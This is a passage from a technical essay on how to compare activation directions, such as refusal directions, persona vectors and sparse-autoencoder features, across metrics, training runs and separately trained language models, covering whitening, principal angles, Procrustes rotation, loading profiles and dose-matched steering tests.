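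The theory applies only at the final layer, though. Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers to future work, and most refusal directions and persona vectors come from the middle of the model. Using the final layer's metric in the middle layers assumes that the layers in between hardly change the directions. The theory also covers only concepts that a pair of single tokens can express. This excludes sycophancy and, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out, truthfulness.

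The harshest criticism of whitening is that it makes nearly everything perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeats a related experiment with emotion words in Gemma-2B, using the same kind of whitening. Words for joy cluster around zero on a sadness direction, rather than on the negative side as one would expect. Made-up categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", also come out perpendicular, and so do concepts in an untrained token matrix. The made-up categories are the weakest evidence because, as a commenter notes, the same words define the axes on which the post plots them. The untrained matrix is stronger evidence, since its geometry can't reflect anything the model has learned. Whitening could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular if there were at least as many dimensions as tokens. Real vocabularies have more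 tokens than dimensions, but the result is similar when the number of dimensions is high.

If whitening pushes the cosine between unrelated concepts towards zero, then in a replication test a high whitened cosine is better evidence of a match than the same value without whitening. A whitened cosine near zero is much less informative, because even opposite concepts may produce it.

### Reporting the cosine under more than one metric

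None of these metrics is right for every purpose, so it is best to report both the ordinary cosine and a whitened one. For directions from the last layer, one can add the cosine under the causal inner product. Each value needs its own split-half ceiling and baseline from other concepts, because changing the metric changes both. A report of a whitened value should also give the number and source of the activations used to estimate the covariance, and the size of any constant added to the covariance.

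Suppose two refusal directions have an ordinary cosine of .70 and a whitened cosine of .10. If the whitened split-half cosines are around .12, noise would produce a value this low, so the whitened comparison can't show whether the directions differ. If they are around .80, the two directions differ in most dimensions once each dimension has equal weight. The .70 then comes mainly from a few directions in which activations in general vary a lot, and the next step is to check whether those directions are related to refusal or reflect something else, such as prompt length.

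### Concepts with several dimensions

Some concepts need more than one direction to represent them. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work that found days of the week and months arranged in circles inside language models, and a circle needs two dimensions. To compare two extractions of such a concept, we have to compare planes or larger subspaces, and comparing individual axes can be misleading.

Factor analysts know this problem as rotational indeterminacy. Factor analysis approximates a table of answers by a product $F\Lambda^\top$, where $F$ contains each person's scores on $k$ factors and $\Lambda$ contains the items' loadings. For any rotation $R$ of the factors,

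$$(FR)(\Lambda R)^\top = F R R^\top \Lambda^\top = F \Lambda^\top$$

so the rotated factors fit the data exactly as well. The data determine the subspace that the factors span, but not the axes within it. If one team reports the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another reports axes turned by 45 degrees, every cosine between their axes is .71 in absolute value. Neither axis has replicated by the usual thresholds, although both teams found the same plane. Psychologists settle on axes by adding a criterion, usually that each item should load on few factors.

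Principal angles compare the subspaces themselves. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on for each dimension of the smaller subspace. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $U^\top V$. For example, the plane through (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the plane through (1, 0, 0) and (0, .6, .8) share a line, so the first cosine is 1. The second is .6, and the average is .8. Rotating the axes within either plane doesn't change these values, but stretching the whole space unevenly can, so principal angles depend on the metric as much as the cosine between two directions does.

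Large subspaces overlap by chance. The squared cosines of the principal angles between two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space average $k/d$. With 256 dimensions out of 4,096, a typical cosine is therefore around .25, sixteen times the value for two random single directions.

### Matching axes one to one

To compare individual axes, the researcher first has to match the axes in one set to those in the other, since their order is arbitrary. The standard tool is the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. If the signs are also arbitrary, the researcher uses the absolute values of the cosines.

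Picking the best match inflates the cosine. The cosines between one direction and $m$ random candidates are roughly normal with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, and the largest of $m$ normal values is around $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations above zero. The best chance match is therefore about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{d}}$$

This value is .05 for 256 candidates in 4,096 dimensions and .16 for 32,768 candidates in 768 dimensions. It is much higher when the activations have a low effective dimension. With 50 effective dimensions in place of $d$, the best of 256 candidates would reach about .47.

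Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, measured the agreement of both axes and subspaces in seven language models. They collected 1,400 sentences, each with rewordings that keep the meaning and edits that change it. For each model, they learned 256 directions, called atoms, that reproduce the effect of the edits while responding little to the rewordings. Each edit could use at most 32 atoms, a limit that serves the same purpose as the factor analysts' criterion. They ran the procedure with five random seeds per model and compared all ten pairs of runs.

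| Comparison | Matched axes, mean absolute cosine | Subspaces, mean cosine of principal angles |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs with different seeds | .66 to .77 | .81 to .89 |
| A run and its starting point | .29 to .34 | .62 to .74 |
| A run and random directions | .045 to .065 | .21 to .31 |

The random row agrees well with the formulas above, but it is too weak a baseline for testing whether the axes recur. If two runs found exactly the same 256-dimensional subspace but chose their axes in it at random, $d$ in the formula would be 256, and the best matches would have cosines of about .2. The observed averages of .66 to .77 are also far above that, so the axes recur to some extent, not only the subspace. Individual matches vary widely. Between 24% and 47% of the matched atoms have cosines above .9, so many of the others must match poorly.

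All five runs for a model started from the same principal components, which weakens the result. The atoms moved far from that starting point, as the second row shows, but the shared start may still have led the runs to similar atoms. Ahtesham and Zhong acknowledge that independent starting points might lead to different atoms. The shared start may also have raised the subspace values, since each run already has a similarity of .62 to .74 with it.

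### The .7 cut-off for sparse-autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders raise the same question on a larger scale. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a feature, has an encoder direction that detects it and a decoder direction that adds it back. Researchers often treat features as the concepts a model uses, so it matters whether retraining the autoencoder with a different seed, on the same language model, produces the same features.

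Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They matched the features twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared by this test, and only 30% were for a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 features.

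Paulo and Belrose chose the .7 threshold from a plot of the share of features that would pass at each possible threshold, rather than deriving it. The cosines form two groups. Features with the same partner in both matchings have an average cosine of .72, and the rest average .33. The two groups are a good reason to draw a line somewhere, but a line between them would be nearer .5. A cut-off of .7 is close to the average of the higher group, so it probably rejects many features that both matchings paired in the same way.

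Chance matching doesn't justify a cut-off of .7 either, because the best chance match in this experiment would be about .16, or somewhat higher if the directions occupy only part of the space. Paulo and Belrose show that pairs above .7 can have matching descriptions, such as percentage signs in both runs, while pairs below it can have different ones. But they picked the pairs above .7 for having good descriptions in both runs, and the pairs below it for having a good description in one run and a bad one in the other, so these examples illustrate the cut-off but don't test it.

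A geometric argument, which Paulo and Belrose don't make, supports a value close to .7. The squared cosines between a unit vector and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most one of them can exceed .5. A cosine above .71 therefore guarantees that no other direction in the set matches as well. The argument is only suggestive here, because an autoencoder with far more features than dimensions can't keep them all perpendicular.

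Later work has adopted the cut-off anyway. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) uses it to test whether penalizing large weights makes features more reproducible in Pythia-70M. With the penalty, the strictly shared fraction of features that remain in use rises from under 2% to about 35%. The average best cosine rises from at most .32 to about .7. Chance would give .19 for 16,384 candidates in 512 dimensions, so the value without the penalty is not very far above chance.

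The penalty also eliminates most of the dictionary, reducing the number of features in use from 16,384 to 1,699 at one setting. The number of shared features rises from at most about 330 to about 600, so most of the gain in the percentage shared comes from discarding features that did not replicate. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an autoencoder with a smaller dictionary from the start would do about as well, but they did not train one.

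## Comparing directions between models

Researchers can compare a retrained autoencoder's features with the old ones coordinate by coordinate, because both sets describe the same language model. Two language models trained from separate random starts have no coordinates in common. To compare a refusal direction from each, a researcher can fit a rotation that maps one model's activations onto the other's, or score the same items on both directions and compare the scores, but both methods can make unrelated directions look alike.

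### Why separately trained models share no coordinates

Each layer of a transformer reads the residual stream $h$ through a weight matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and adds its result back through another matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$. Take any rotation $Q$ and change the weights to

$$W_{\text{in}}' = W_{\text{in}}\,Q^\top, \qquad W_{\text{out}}' = Q\,W_{\text{out}}$$

If we rotate the residual stream from $h$ to $Qh$ and replace a layer's input weights $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$, the layer computes $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Qh = W_{\text{in}}h$, as before. If we also rotate the layer's output and change the token embeddings and output matrix to match, every prediction stays the same, so training doesn't determine $Q$.

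Murphy and Brostow (2026) show in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that when a model normalizes the residual stream by dividing it by its overall size, the only linear changes of coordinates its weights can absorb are rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions still has more than eight million free parameters.

Suppose a model's residual stream has two coordinates and its refusal direction is (1, 0). If we rotate the stream by 90 degrees and adjust the weights to compensate, the refusal direction becomes (0, 1). The two models behave identically, but the cosine between their refusal directions is 0. With a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine would typically be within a few hundredths of 0. A raw cosine near 0 between separately trained models is therefore no evidence that their refusal directions differ. If the models'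 residual streams have different widths, the cosine isn't defined.

Checkpoints and fine-tunes of one model are an exception, because they inherit their coordinates from the same starting weights. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared the base version of Gemma 2 27B with its instruction-tuned version. They had the instruction-tuned model play many characters, ran both models on the resulting replies, and averaged the activations for each character. The averages for the same character had cosines above .99 between the two models, partly because they include the large mean that all activations share and because both models read the same text. The principal components of the averages are better evidence of shared coordinates, because Lu and colleagues subtracted the mean over characters before computing them. The first three had cosines of .93, .87 and .83 between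 the two models, which would be practically impossible if the models had unrelated coordinates.

The exception weakens as training goes on. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a cosine of about .3 between persona vectors from the earliest usable checkpoint and the end of pretraining. This could mean that the model came to represent the trait differently, or that the whole activation space rotated. To tell these apart, one can fit a rotation between the two checkpoints' activations on ordinary text and test whether it aligns their activations on new text better than no rotation does. The exception also doesn't cover a model trained from scratch on another model's outputs, which has its own coordinates even if it copies the other's behaviour.

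### Fitting a rotation

To fit a rotation, the researcher needs anchors, inputs that both models can read, such as the same sentences. Let $X$ hold model A's activations for $k$ anchors, one per row, and let $Y$ hold model B's activations for the same anchors in the same order. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection that brings $X$ as close as possible to $Y$:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert XQ - Y\rVert^2$$

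Multiplying out the square gives $\lVert X\rVert^2 + \lVert Y\rVert^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^\top X^\top Y)$. Only the last term depends on $Q$, so we have to make the trace as large as possible. Take the singular value decomposition $X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal matrices and $\Sigma$ has the singular values $\sigma_i$ on its diagonal. The trace becomes

$$\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma\, V^\top Q^\top U) \le \sum_i \sigma_i$$

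because $V^\top Q^\top U$ is itself orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The two sides are equal when that matrix is the identity, which gives

$$Q = UV^\top$$

Peter Schönemann published this solution in 1966. A direction $u$ from model A, written as a row, becomes $uQ$ in model B's coordinates, where one can compute the cosine similarity between $uQ$ and model B's own direction. If the models have different widths, the same formula gives a map that rotates and also drops or adds dimensions.

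### How fitting manufactures agreement

With a single anchor, the fit is always perfect, because any unit vector can be rotated onto any other, even a refusal direction from one model onto a sycophancy direction from another. With two anchors, the fit is perfect if the angle between them is the same in both models. In thousands of dimensions, the two angles are nearly always close, because unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. A rotation can therefore match a few hundred random vectors to a few hundred others almost exactly.

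We can calculate the agreement to expect from chance. Let every entry of $X$ and $Y$ be an independent standard normal number, so that the two sets have nothing in common, and let both models have $d$ dimensions. Each entry of $X^\top Y$ is a sum of $k$ products with mean 0 and variance 1. When $k$ is much larger than $d$, the matrix behaves like $\sqrt{k}$ times a $d \times d$ matrix of independent standard normal numbers. The singular values of such a matrix lie between 0 and about $2\sqrt d$ and average $\frac{8}{3\pi}\sqrt d$, or about $.85\sqrt d$. The best rotation brings the total inner product up to the sum of the singular values, $d \times .85\sqrt d \times \sqrt k$. The lengths of $X$ and $Y$, each taken as one long vector, are both about $\sqrt{kd}$. Dividing gives an average cosine of about

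$$.85\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}$$

When $k$ is no larger than $d$, a similar calculation gives $1 - k/(4d)$.

| Anchors, in 4,096 dimensions | Average cosine after rotation, for random data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 128 | .99 |
| 1,024 | .94 |
| 4,096 | .75 |
| 16,384 | .41 |
| 65,536 | .21 |

An average cosine of .94 on the same 1,024 sentences used to fit the rotation doesn't show that the two models' directions correspond. Real activations don't vary equally in all dimensions, so the effective dimension predicts chance agreement better than $d$ does, and it falls faster than the table suggests once there are more anchors than effective dimensions. Shuffling the anchors in a real experiment gives a more reliable estimate of chance agreement than the formula. When Murphy and Brostow matched words between language models, their measure of similarity after rotation was .77, compared with .40 when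 they paired the words at random.

Factor analysts have the same problem, because they also rotate one study's factors towards another's before computing congruence. Since the 1970s they have had simulated tables of the congruence that random loadings reach when matched as closely as possible. The formula above gives a rough estimate of this effect if we count items as anchors and factors as dimensions. With five factors, chance congruence after rotation is about .38 for 25 items and about .57 for ten. Congruence also depends on the fitting criterion. *Orthogonal procrustes rotation maximizing congruence* (Brokken, 1983) replaced the least-squares criterion with one that maximizes the congruence coefficients themselves, which made them slightly higher in the examples.

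A random baseline must have the same size as the data. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) used language models to place 19 human values, such as hedonism and security, on a two-dimensional map based on the wording of questionnaire items. They then rotated this map onto one made from people's answers in 49 countries. The congruence was .88 for the first dimension and .82 for the second. They also applied the same rotation to pairs of random sets a thousand times, and these almost never reached values as high.

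However, their random sets seem to have had 1,000 points each instead of 19. In two dimensions, the expected chance congruence is about .04 for 1,000 points but about .27 for 19. The .88 and .82 are far above either value, so the conclusion about that model stands. But the weakest of the five models they tested had congruences of .53 and .26. Random sets of 19 points would have an average congruence at least that high about one time in nine, whereas a baseline of 1,000 points would make the result look highly significant.

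### Held-out anchors and held-out concepts

The remedy is to fit the rotation on one set of anchors and measure agreement on others. For random data, the expected cosine on new anchors is 0, however well the rotation fits the old ones. As with split-half cosines, related anchors should all be on the same side of the split. Murphy and Brostow, for instance, never test a word that shares a stem with one used for fitting.

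Testing a rotation on held-out anchors does not help if the activations still contain their shared mean. In the last layer of GPT-2, for example, that mean alone gives any two activations a cosine of about .92. If both models are like this, a rotation that lines up their means will give about the same cosine between any text in one model and any text in the other, including texts not used to fit it. The researcher should therefore subtract each model's mean before fitting, and check that a rotation fitted on randomly paired anchors gives cosines near 0 on held-out anchors.

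The concept under test must also be absent from the data used to fit the rotation. If a researcher compares refusal directions using harmful and harmless requests as anchors, the anchors differ mainly in the contrast that defines both directions. Fitting the rotation to those anchors in effect fits it to make the refusal directions match. Ordinary text on many subjects is a safer choice of anchors.

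General anchors, however, can miss the direction being compared. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) rotated activations between languages within a single model. They fitted each rotation using 750 factual claims, available in both English and the other language, as anchors, in models with at least 3,072 dimensions. With fewer anchors than dimensions, many rotations fit equally well, because the anchors don't determine what a rotation does outside the space they span. This hardly mattered for their purpose. The directions outside that space carried at most 1.7% of a held-out activation, and choosing a different solution changed the results by less than .001.

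That reassurance applies only to new claims that resemble the old ones. Only about a quarter of the squared length of a random direction in 3,072 dimensions would lie in the span of 750 anchors, and the solution would send the rest somewhere arbitrary. Before mapping a refusal direction, a researcher should report how much of its squared length lies in that span. If only 30% does, a low cosine after mapping is weak evidence that the two models' refusal directions differ.

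Even a good rotation is imperfect, so a cosine after mapping should be compared with the cosines for other traits. Researchers can extract directions for 50 other traits in both models and map them with the same rotation. Suppose that after mapping, the two models' directions for the same trait have an average cosine of .60, while directions for different traits average .05 with a standard deviation of .15. A cosine of .55 for refusal would then mean that refusal matches about as well as most traits do. If the average for matching traits were .90, the same .55 would suggest a real difference between the models' refusal directions.

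### Whether a rotation is enough

These comparisons assume that two separately trained models differ by something close to a rotation. Normalization does not guarantee this. Murphy and Brostow point out that it limits the coordinate changes that preserve a single model's behaviour, but the angles between concepts could still differ between two models. Several recent studies have tested the assumption on held-out data.

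*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) tests the strictest separation between models, using models that each learned a single language and shared no training text, vocabulary or weights. For every pair among nine languages, the researchers took about 5,000 sentences with translations, fitted a rotation between the two models' activations on 80% of them, and used it to find the translation of each remaining sentence by cosine similarity. The nearest activation belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. When they added the fitting sentences to the candidates, accuracy was still 77.5%.

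More flexible maps did worse on this test. An unrestricted linear map brought the activations closer to their targets, with a mean squared error of .44 compared with .69 for the rotation, but it found the right sentence only 81.4% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it lowers the error by stretching some axes and shrinking others, which distorts the angles that retrieval depends on. Ahmad and colleagues saw a more extreme result, in which a rotation helped all eight models judge claims in other languages, while an unrestricted map fitted on the same 750 pairs did worse than leaving the activations unchanged. With fewer anchors than dimensions, an unrestricted map can fit any targets perfectly, so it creates even more artificial agreement than a rotation does.

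Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the German model could use rotated activations from the English model. In a sentence about capitals, they replaced the German model's activation at one country's name with the English model's rotated activation for another country. This made the other country's capital more likely as the answer in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the replacement came from the German model and about 50% for random activations with the same mean and covariance. Across five target languages, the rotation succeeded 66% to 85% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the starting layer for each language by how well the method worked at that layer. But they fitted the rotation to whole sentences rather than to this task, so it can't have learned the answers.

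In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) compared steering a model with directions rotated from another model and steering it with its own, native directions. They computed directions for ten topics, such as gardening and video games, from the labelled autoencoder features of a Gemma model, and rotated them into an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They also extracted native directions for the same topics from Llama. The score was the largest increase in the share of generated texts about the topic, as a percentage of the largest increase possible. Averaged over five layers, the rotated directions scored 32.2, the native ones 37.8 and random ones 2.5. The gap between native and rotated directions averaged 5.6 points but varied by layer. It was 14 points at layer 19, where the native directions worked best, and at layer 3 the rotated directions did slightly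 better.

The number of anchors made a large difference. In another test, Puri and colleagues used the rotation to find the Llama feature that corresponded to a given concept, where a score of 1 meant the right feature always ranked first. The score was .36 with 1,000 anchor texts, .85 with 10,000 and .97 with 500,000. At 1,000 anchors even random data would fit almost perfectly, so checking the agreement on the anchors would not have revealed the poor result.

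Murphy and Brostow ran the broadest of these tests, with 17 language models from five families. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, at that position or later in the text. They fitted rotations between models on 6,000 words, then used them to map the directions for 300 other words into a second model. Steering a model towards "dog" also makes related words such as "puppy" more likely, so they compared the mapped direction's side effects on 2,499 other words with those of the second model's own direction. The rank correlation was .78 in the middle layers and .72 in the late ones. The best linear map reached .85 and .78, while rotations fitted on shuffled words gave at most 0.

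A rotation reportedly recovers 92% of the effect that the best linear map transfers between models, but that map can itself have much less effect than the receiving model's own direction. Between language models and image classifiers never trained on text, a rotation recovered about 85% of the linear map's effect but only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction.

Some of the agreement in the language models also comes from the last step of the network. When Murphy and Brostow ignored the intermediate layers and fitted a linear map directly between the two models' output vectors for words, the correlation was already .68. Two models that use words in similar ways will have similar output vectors, which alone would make many directions for words look alike in the later layers. The comparison was much clearer about a quarter of the way through the network, where the output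 vectors gave correlations below .5 and the best linear map between the layers' own directions gave about .85.

A rotation seems to fall short mostly because it can't adjust for scale. When Murphy and Brostow whitened each model's directions before rotating them and restored the second model's scale afterwards, the correlations rose to .84 and .77, almost as high as with the best linear map. Whitening before the fit is worth trying when a plain rotation does badly on held-out anchors, as long as there are enough data for it.

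A rotation is a good approximation for much of what language models represent, but the main tests used words, sentences, facts and topics, which models learn from broadly similar text. Refusal and sycophancy depend heavily on later training, which differs between companies. A rotation that works for gardening may not work as well for refusal, so the comparison with other traits should include some that also depend on later training.

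### Comparing loading profiles

The second method compares loading profiles, which are the lists of scores that the same items get on each direction, so it requires no fitting. To compare directions from different models, the researcher projects each model's activations onto that model's own direction.

No rotation is necessary, because rotating a model's activations and its direction together leaves every score unchanged:

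$$(aQ)\cdot(uQ) = a\,QQ^\top u^\top = a\cdot u$$

The two models can also have different widths. This is the method for activation directions that most resembles how psychologists compare factors between two groups of people, with the two models in place of the groups.

The usual measure for profiles is the ordinary correlation. A model's large mean activation adds the same arbitrary amount to every item's score, which can inflate the congruence coefficient, as Pinneau and Newhouse described. If each profile's mean equaled its standard deviation, a correlation of .56 would correspond to a congruence of .78. Subtracting each model's average activation over the items first makes the two measures equal.

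### The Assistant Axis study

Lu and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of this kind in January 2026. They wanted to know how language models represent the characters they can play, including the default helpful assistant. With the help of another model, they listed 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost, pirate and hive. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 240 questions in every role, under five different instructions per role. A judge model removed replies that were out of character, and the researchers averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get a vector for each role.

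In each model, they then computed the principal components of the role vectors. A role's loading on a component is the cosine between its vector and that component. To compare components between models, they correlated the loadings across roles. They repeated the procedure with 240 character traits, such as calm and sarcastic, in place of roles.

| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two |
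|---|---|---|
| Roles, first | above .92 | above .92 |
| Roles, second | .89 | below .61 |
| Roles, third | .56 | near 0 |
| Traits, first | above .81 | .93 with Qwen, above .81 with Llama |
| Traits, second | .86 | above .70 |
| Traits, third | .91 | above .72 |

The first role component runs from characters like the bard and the ghost to roles like the evaluator and the consultant, which resemble the default assistant. The second separates collective beings, such as a swarm, from individuals, such as a teenager, in Qwen and Llama, but runs from informal to systematic roles in Gemma. By the psychologists' convention, the first component has at least fair similarity across all three models, and the second has fair similarity only between Qwen and Llama. The third doesn't replicate in any pair of models. Lu and colleagues required a similarity of .85 before giving two trait components the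 same label.

That convention applies to congruence coefficients, and these are correlations. The two measures probably differ little here, because Lu and colleagues subtracted the average role vector before computing the components, which should leave the loadings with a mean near 0. A more serious problem is that nobody has calibrated the cut-offs for role loadings.

The low values for the later components are also hard to interpret, because a principal component depends on all the others. If two dimensions account for nearly the same amount of variation, small differences can swap them or mix them together. Gemma's activations may well separate swarms from teenagers, but along a mixture of its second, third and fourth components. One could test this by using Gemma's loadings on its first ten components to predict Qwen's loadings on its second, and checking the predictions on roles left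 out of the fit. Accurate predictions would mean that Gemma has the distinction, but not as a separate component.

The Assistant Axis, the steering direction that gives the study its name, is the difference between a model's average activation when it answers as itself and the average over all the roles it plays. It is distinct from the first component, but the cosine between the two in the middle layer was above .71 in all three models. Lu and colleagues recommend the axis over the first component for work on other models, where the largest variation among roles may be something else. The correlations above .92 are for the first component, so they support the replication of the Assistant Axis only indirectly.

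### How the choice of items affects the match

A profile match depends on the items at least as much as on the directions. Suppose half the items are fantastical characters and half are office jobs. In both models the characters score around −1 and the jobs around +1, and within each half the scores have a standard deviation of .5 and are uncorrelated between the models. The correlation between the two profiles is then 1/(1 + .25), or .80. The directions agree only on the coarse distinction between characters and jobs, and most directions related to fantasy, formality or usefulness would show the same agreement.

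Choosing extreme items has a similar effect. If two profiles have a correlation of .50 over a broad, normally distributed set of items, keeping only the top and bottom tenth on the first profile raises the correlation to about .72. A list written to cover as wide a range as possible, like the 275 roles, will tend to give higher correlations than a list of similar roles. Results can also differ between types of items. Qwen's and Llama's third components had a correlation of .56 for roles and .91 for traits, so a researcher who had run only the role version would have drawn a very different conclusion about the third dimension from one who had run only the trait version. This comparison isn't a pure test of item choice, because the different items also produced different components.

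Directions are better compared on items that were not used to extract them. The Assistant Axis study uses the same roles to define each component and to compute its loadings. If the list contains a strong contrast, such as ghosts and consultants, the first component in every model will tend to capture it, and the loadings will then agree on it. Extracting the components from half of the roles and correlating the loadings on the other half would show whether the match extends to roles that did not influence the directions. Each model also wrote its own replies, so differences in how two models play a role can lower the correlation. Running both models on the same fixed texts would remove this effect, but quirks in the wording of those texts would then affect both profiles.

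For a refusal direction, the most useful items are those for which rival interpretations predict different scores. Harmful requests will score high and harmless ones low on a refusal direction, but also on the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues separated from it. If the items include only these two kinds of request, a refusal direction from one model and a harmfulness direction from another could have almost identical profiles. Adding harmless requests that a model refuses, and harmful ones that it answers, would distinguish the two directions. Models can differ in which requests they refuse, so this has to be checked for each model.

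A permutation test shows how large a correlation between two profiles could arise by chance. The researcher shuffles the items in one profile, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a correlation at least as high as the real one. With 275 unrelated items, the shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of about .06, so the correlation of .56 between Qwen and Llama on the third role component would be highly significant. Like the comparison with uniformly random directions, this test can reject only the hypothesis that the profiles are unrelated. It also treats the items as interchangeable, although near-synonyms such as "ghost" and "wraith" provide less evidence than two independent items would.

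A stricter version shuffles only within groups of similar items. In the example with fantastical characters and office jobs, ghosts could be swapped with pirates and consultants with reviewers, but not ghosts with consultants. The shuffled correlations would then also be around .80, showing that the match doesn't go beyond the difference between the two groups. Because the grouping is a judgement call, the researcher should choose it before looking at the scores. The baseline from other concepts also applies to profiles. If the first model's refusal profile correlates at .80 with the second model's refusal profile and at .75 with its politeness profile, the items barely separate refusal from politeness.

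The items can also be other directions. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) extracted directions for 16 psychological scales, such as loneliness and life satisfaction, and computed the 120 cosines between them inside each model. They compared these cosines with the correlations between the same scales among 272 Taiwanese students. The match was .66 for the largest instruction-tuned model and at most .14 for any base model. To test whether the match could be due to chance, they shuffled the names of the scales, which moves all 15 cosines of a scale together. Shuffling the cosines one by one would have exaggerated the evidence, because cosines that share a scale are not independent.

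The comparison between a model and a group of people also works between two models. A refusal direction's cosines with 50 other directions in its own model form a loading profile, and rotating the model doesn't change them. The match again depends on the choice of the 50 directions, and their signs must follow the same convention in both models. Murphy and Brostow made this type of comparison for words, using inner products instead of cosines. The inner products between held-out words' directions correlated at .76 across pairs of language models, without any rotation.

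## Testing whether two directions have the same effect on behaviour

A loading profile records how strongly each text activates a direction, but not what happens when someone adds that direction to a model's activations. To compare the effects of two directions, a researcher steers the model with each and measures the target behaviour, the side effects on other behaviour and the quality of the text. The comparison is fair only if both directions steer the model equally strongly, and scaling them to the same length does not ensure this.

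### Equal length is not equal dose

Raw difference-of-means vectors vary a lot in length. Braun found that individual pair differences have similar lengths across datasets, but their averages do not, because differences that point in opposing directions cancel out. If a researcher adds the raw vectors to a model's activations, the vector from the dataset with more consistent pairs changes the activations more.

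Rescaling the vectors to the same length doesn't equalize their effects either. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) compared an anger vector with a random vector of the same length in GPT-2-XL, and the random vector changed the next-token probabilities more. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* found the opposite in the speech model Moshi when it injected four random directions of the same length as its emotion directions. A classifier's average score for "neutral" was .60 without steering, between .53 and .60 with the random directions, and between .01 and .13 with the emotion directions.

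One remedy, which Luo and colleagues used for their sycophancy directions, is to measure the dose on unrelated text. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, take a set $N$ of neutral sentences and compute

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\, p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering. The KL divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. They read each direction's effect at the strength where $K$ reaches a fixed budget.

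With this matching, Sadeghi and Becker compared a series of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment in three models. The series ranged from the plain difference of means to a direction adjusted to separate the two classes of text as well as possible. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of means than the direction that detected the concept best. Two directions can therefore be equally good at scoring texts and still steer differently, so a match between loading profiles can't replace a steering test. Sadeghi and Becker also warn that equal disturbance on neutral text does not guarantee equal disturbance on the task.

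The alternative is to match the target effect and compare the side effects. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjusted each steering method until one form of a verb, such as "runs" rather than "run", had a relative probability of .3, .5, .7 or .9. They then measured how much the probabilities of all other words had changed. The comparison includes only cases where both methods reach the target, so a method that often fails can look better than it is unless the researcher also reports the failures.

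Some researchers calculate a strength instead of measuring the dose. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) derives an upper limit on the KL divergence and picks the largest strength that stays within it. This keeps the divergence from exceeding the limit, but two directions can fall short of it by different amounts.

The test also needs to apply the same steering operation to both directions, at several strengths. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares two operations that turn an activation towards the same direction. One preserves the activation's length and the other lets it change. The two give similar results at low strengths, but at high strengths the operation that lets the length change usually does much less damage to the model's fluency and general knowledge. A researcher who used a different operation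 for each direction could mistake this effect for a difference between the directions.

### A cosine weighted by effect on the output

For small steps, we can calculate the dose from the model's weights. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation at the steering layer into the resulting change at the final layer. Let $H$ be the covariance of the token vectors in the output matrix, with each token weighted by its current probability. Wang and colleagues show that a steering step $\delta$ changes the next-token distribution by

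$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top H J$$

This matrix $G$, the Fisher metric carried back to the steering layer, can take the place of the inverse covariance in the whitened cosine. The weighted cosine $\cos_G(u, v)$ is then the inner product $u^\top G\,v$ divided by the weighted lengths of the two vectors, which are the square roots of $u^\top G\,u$ and $v^\top G\,v$.

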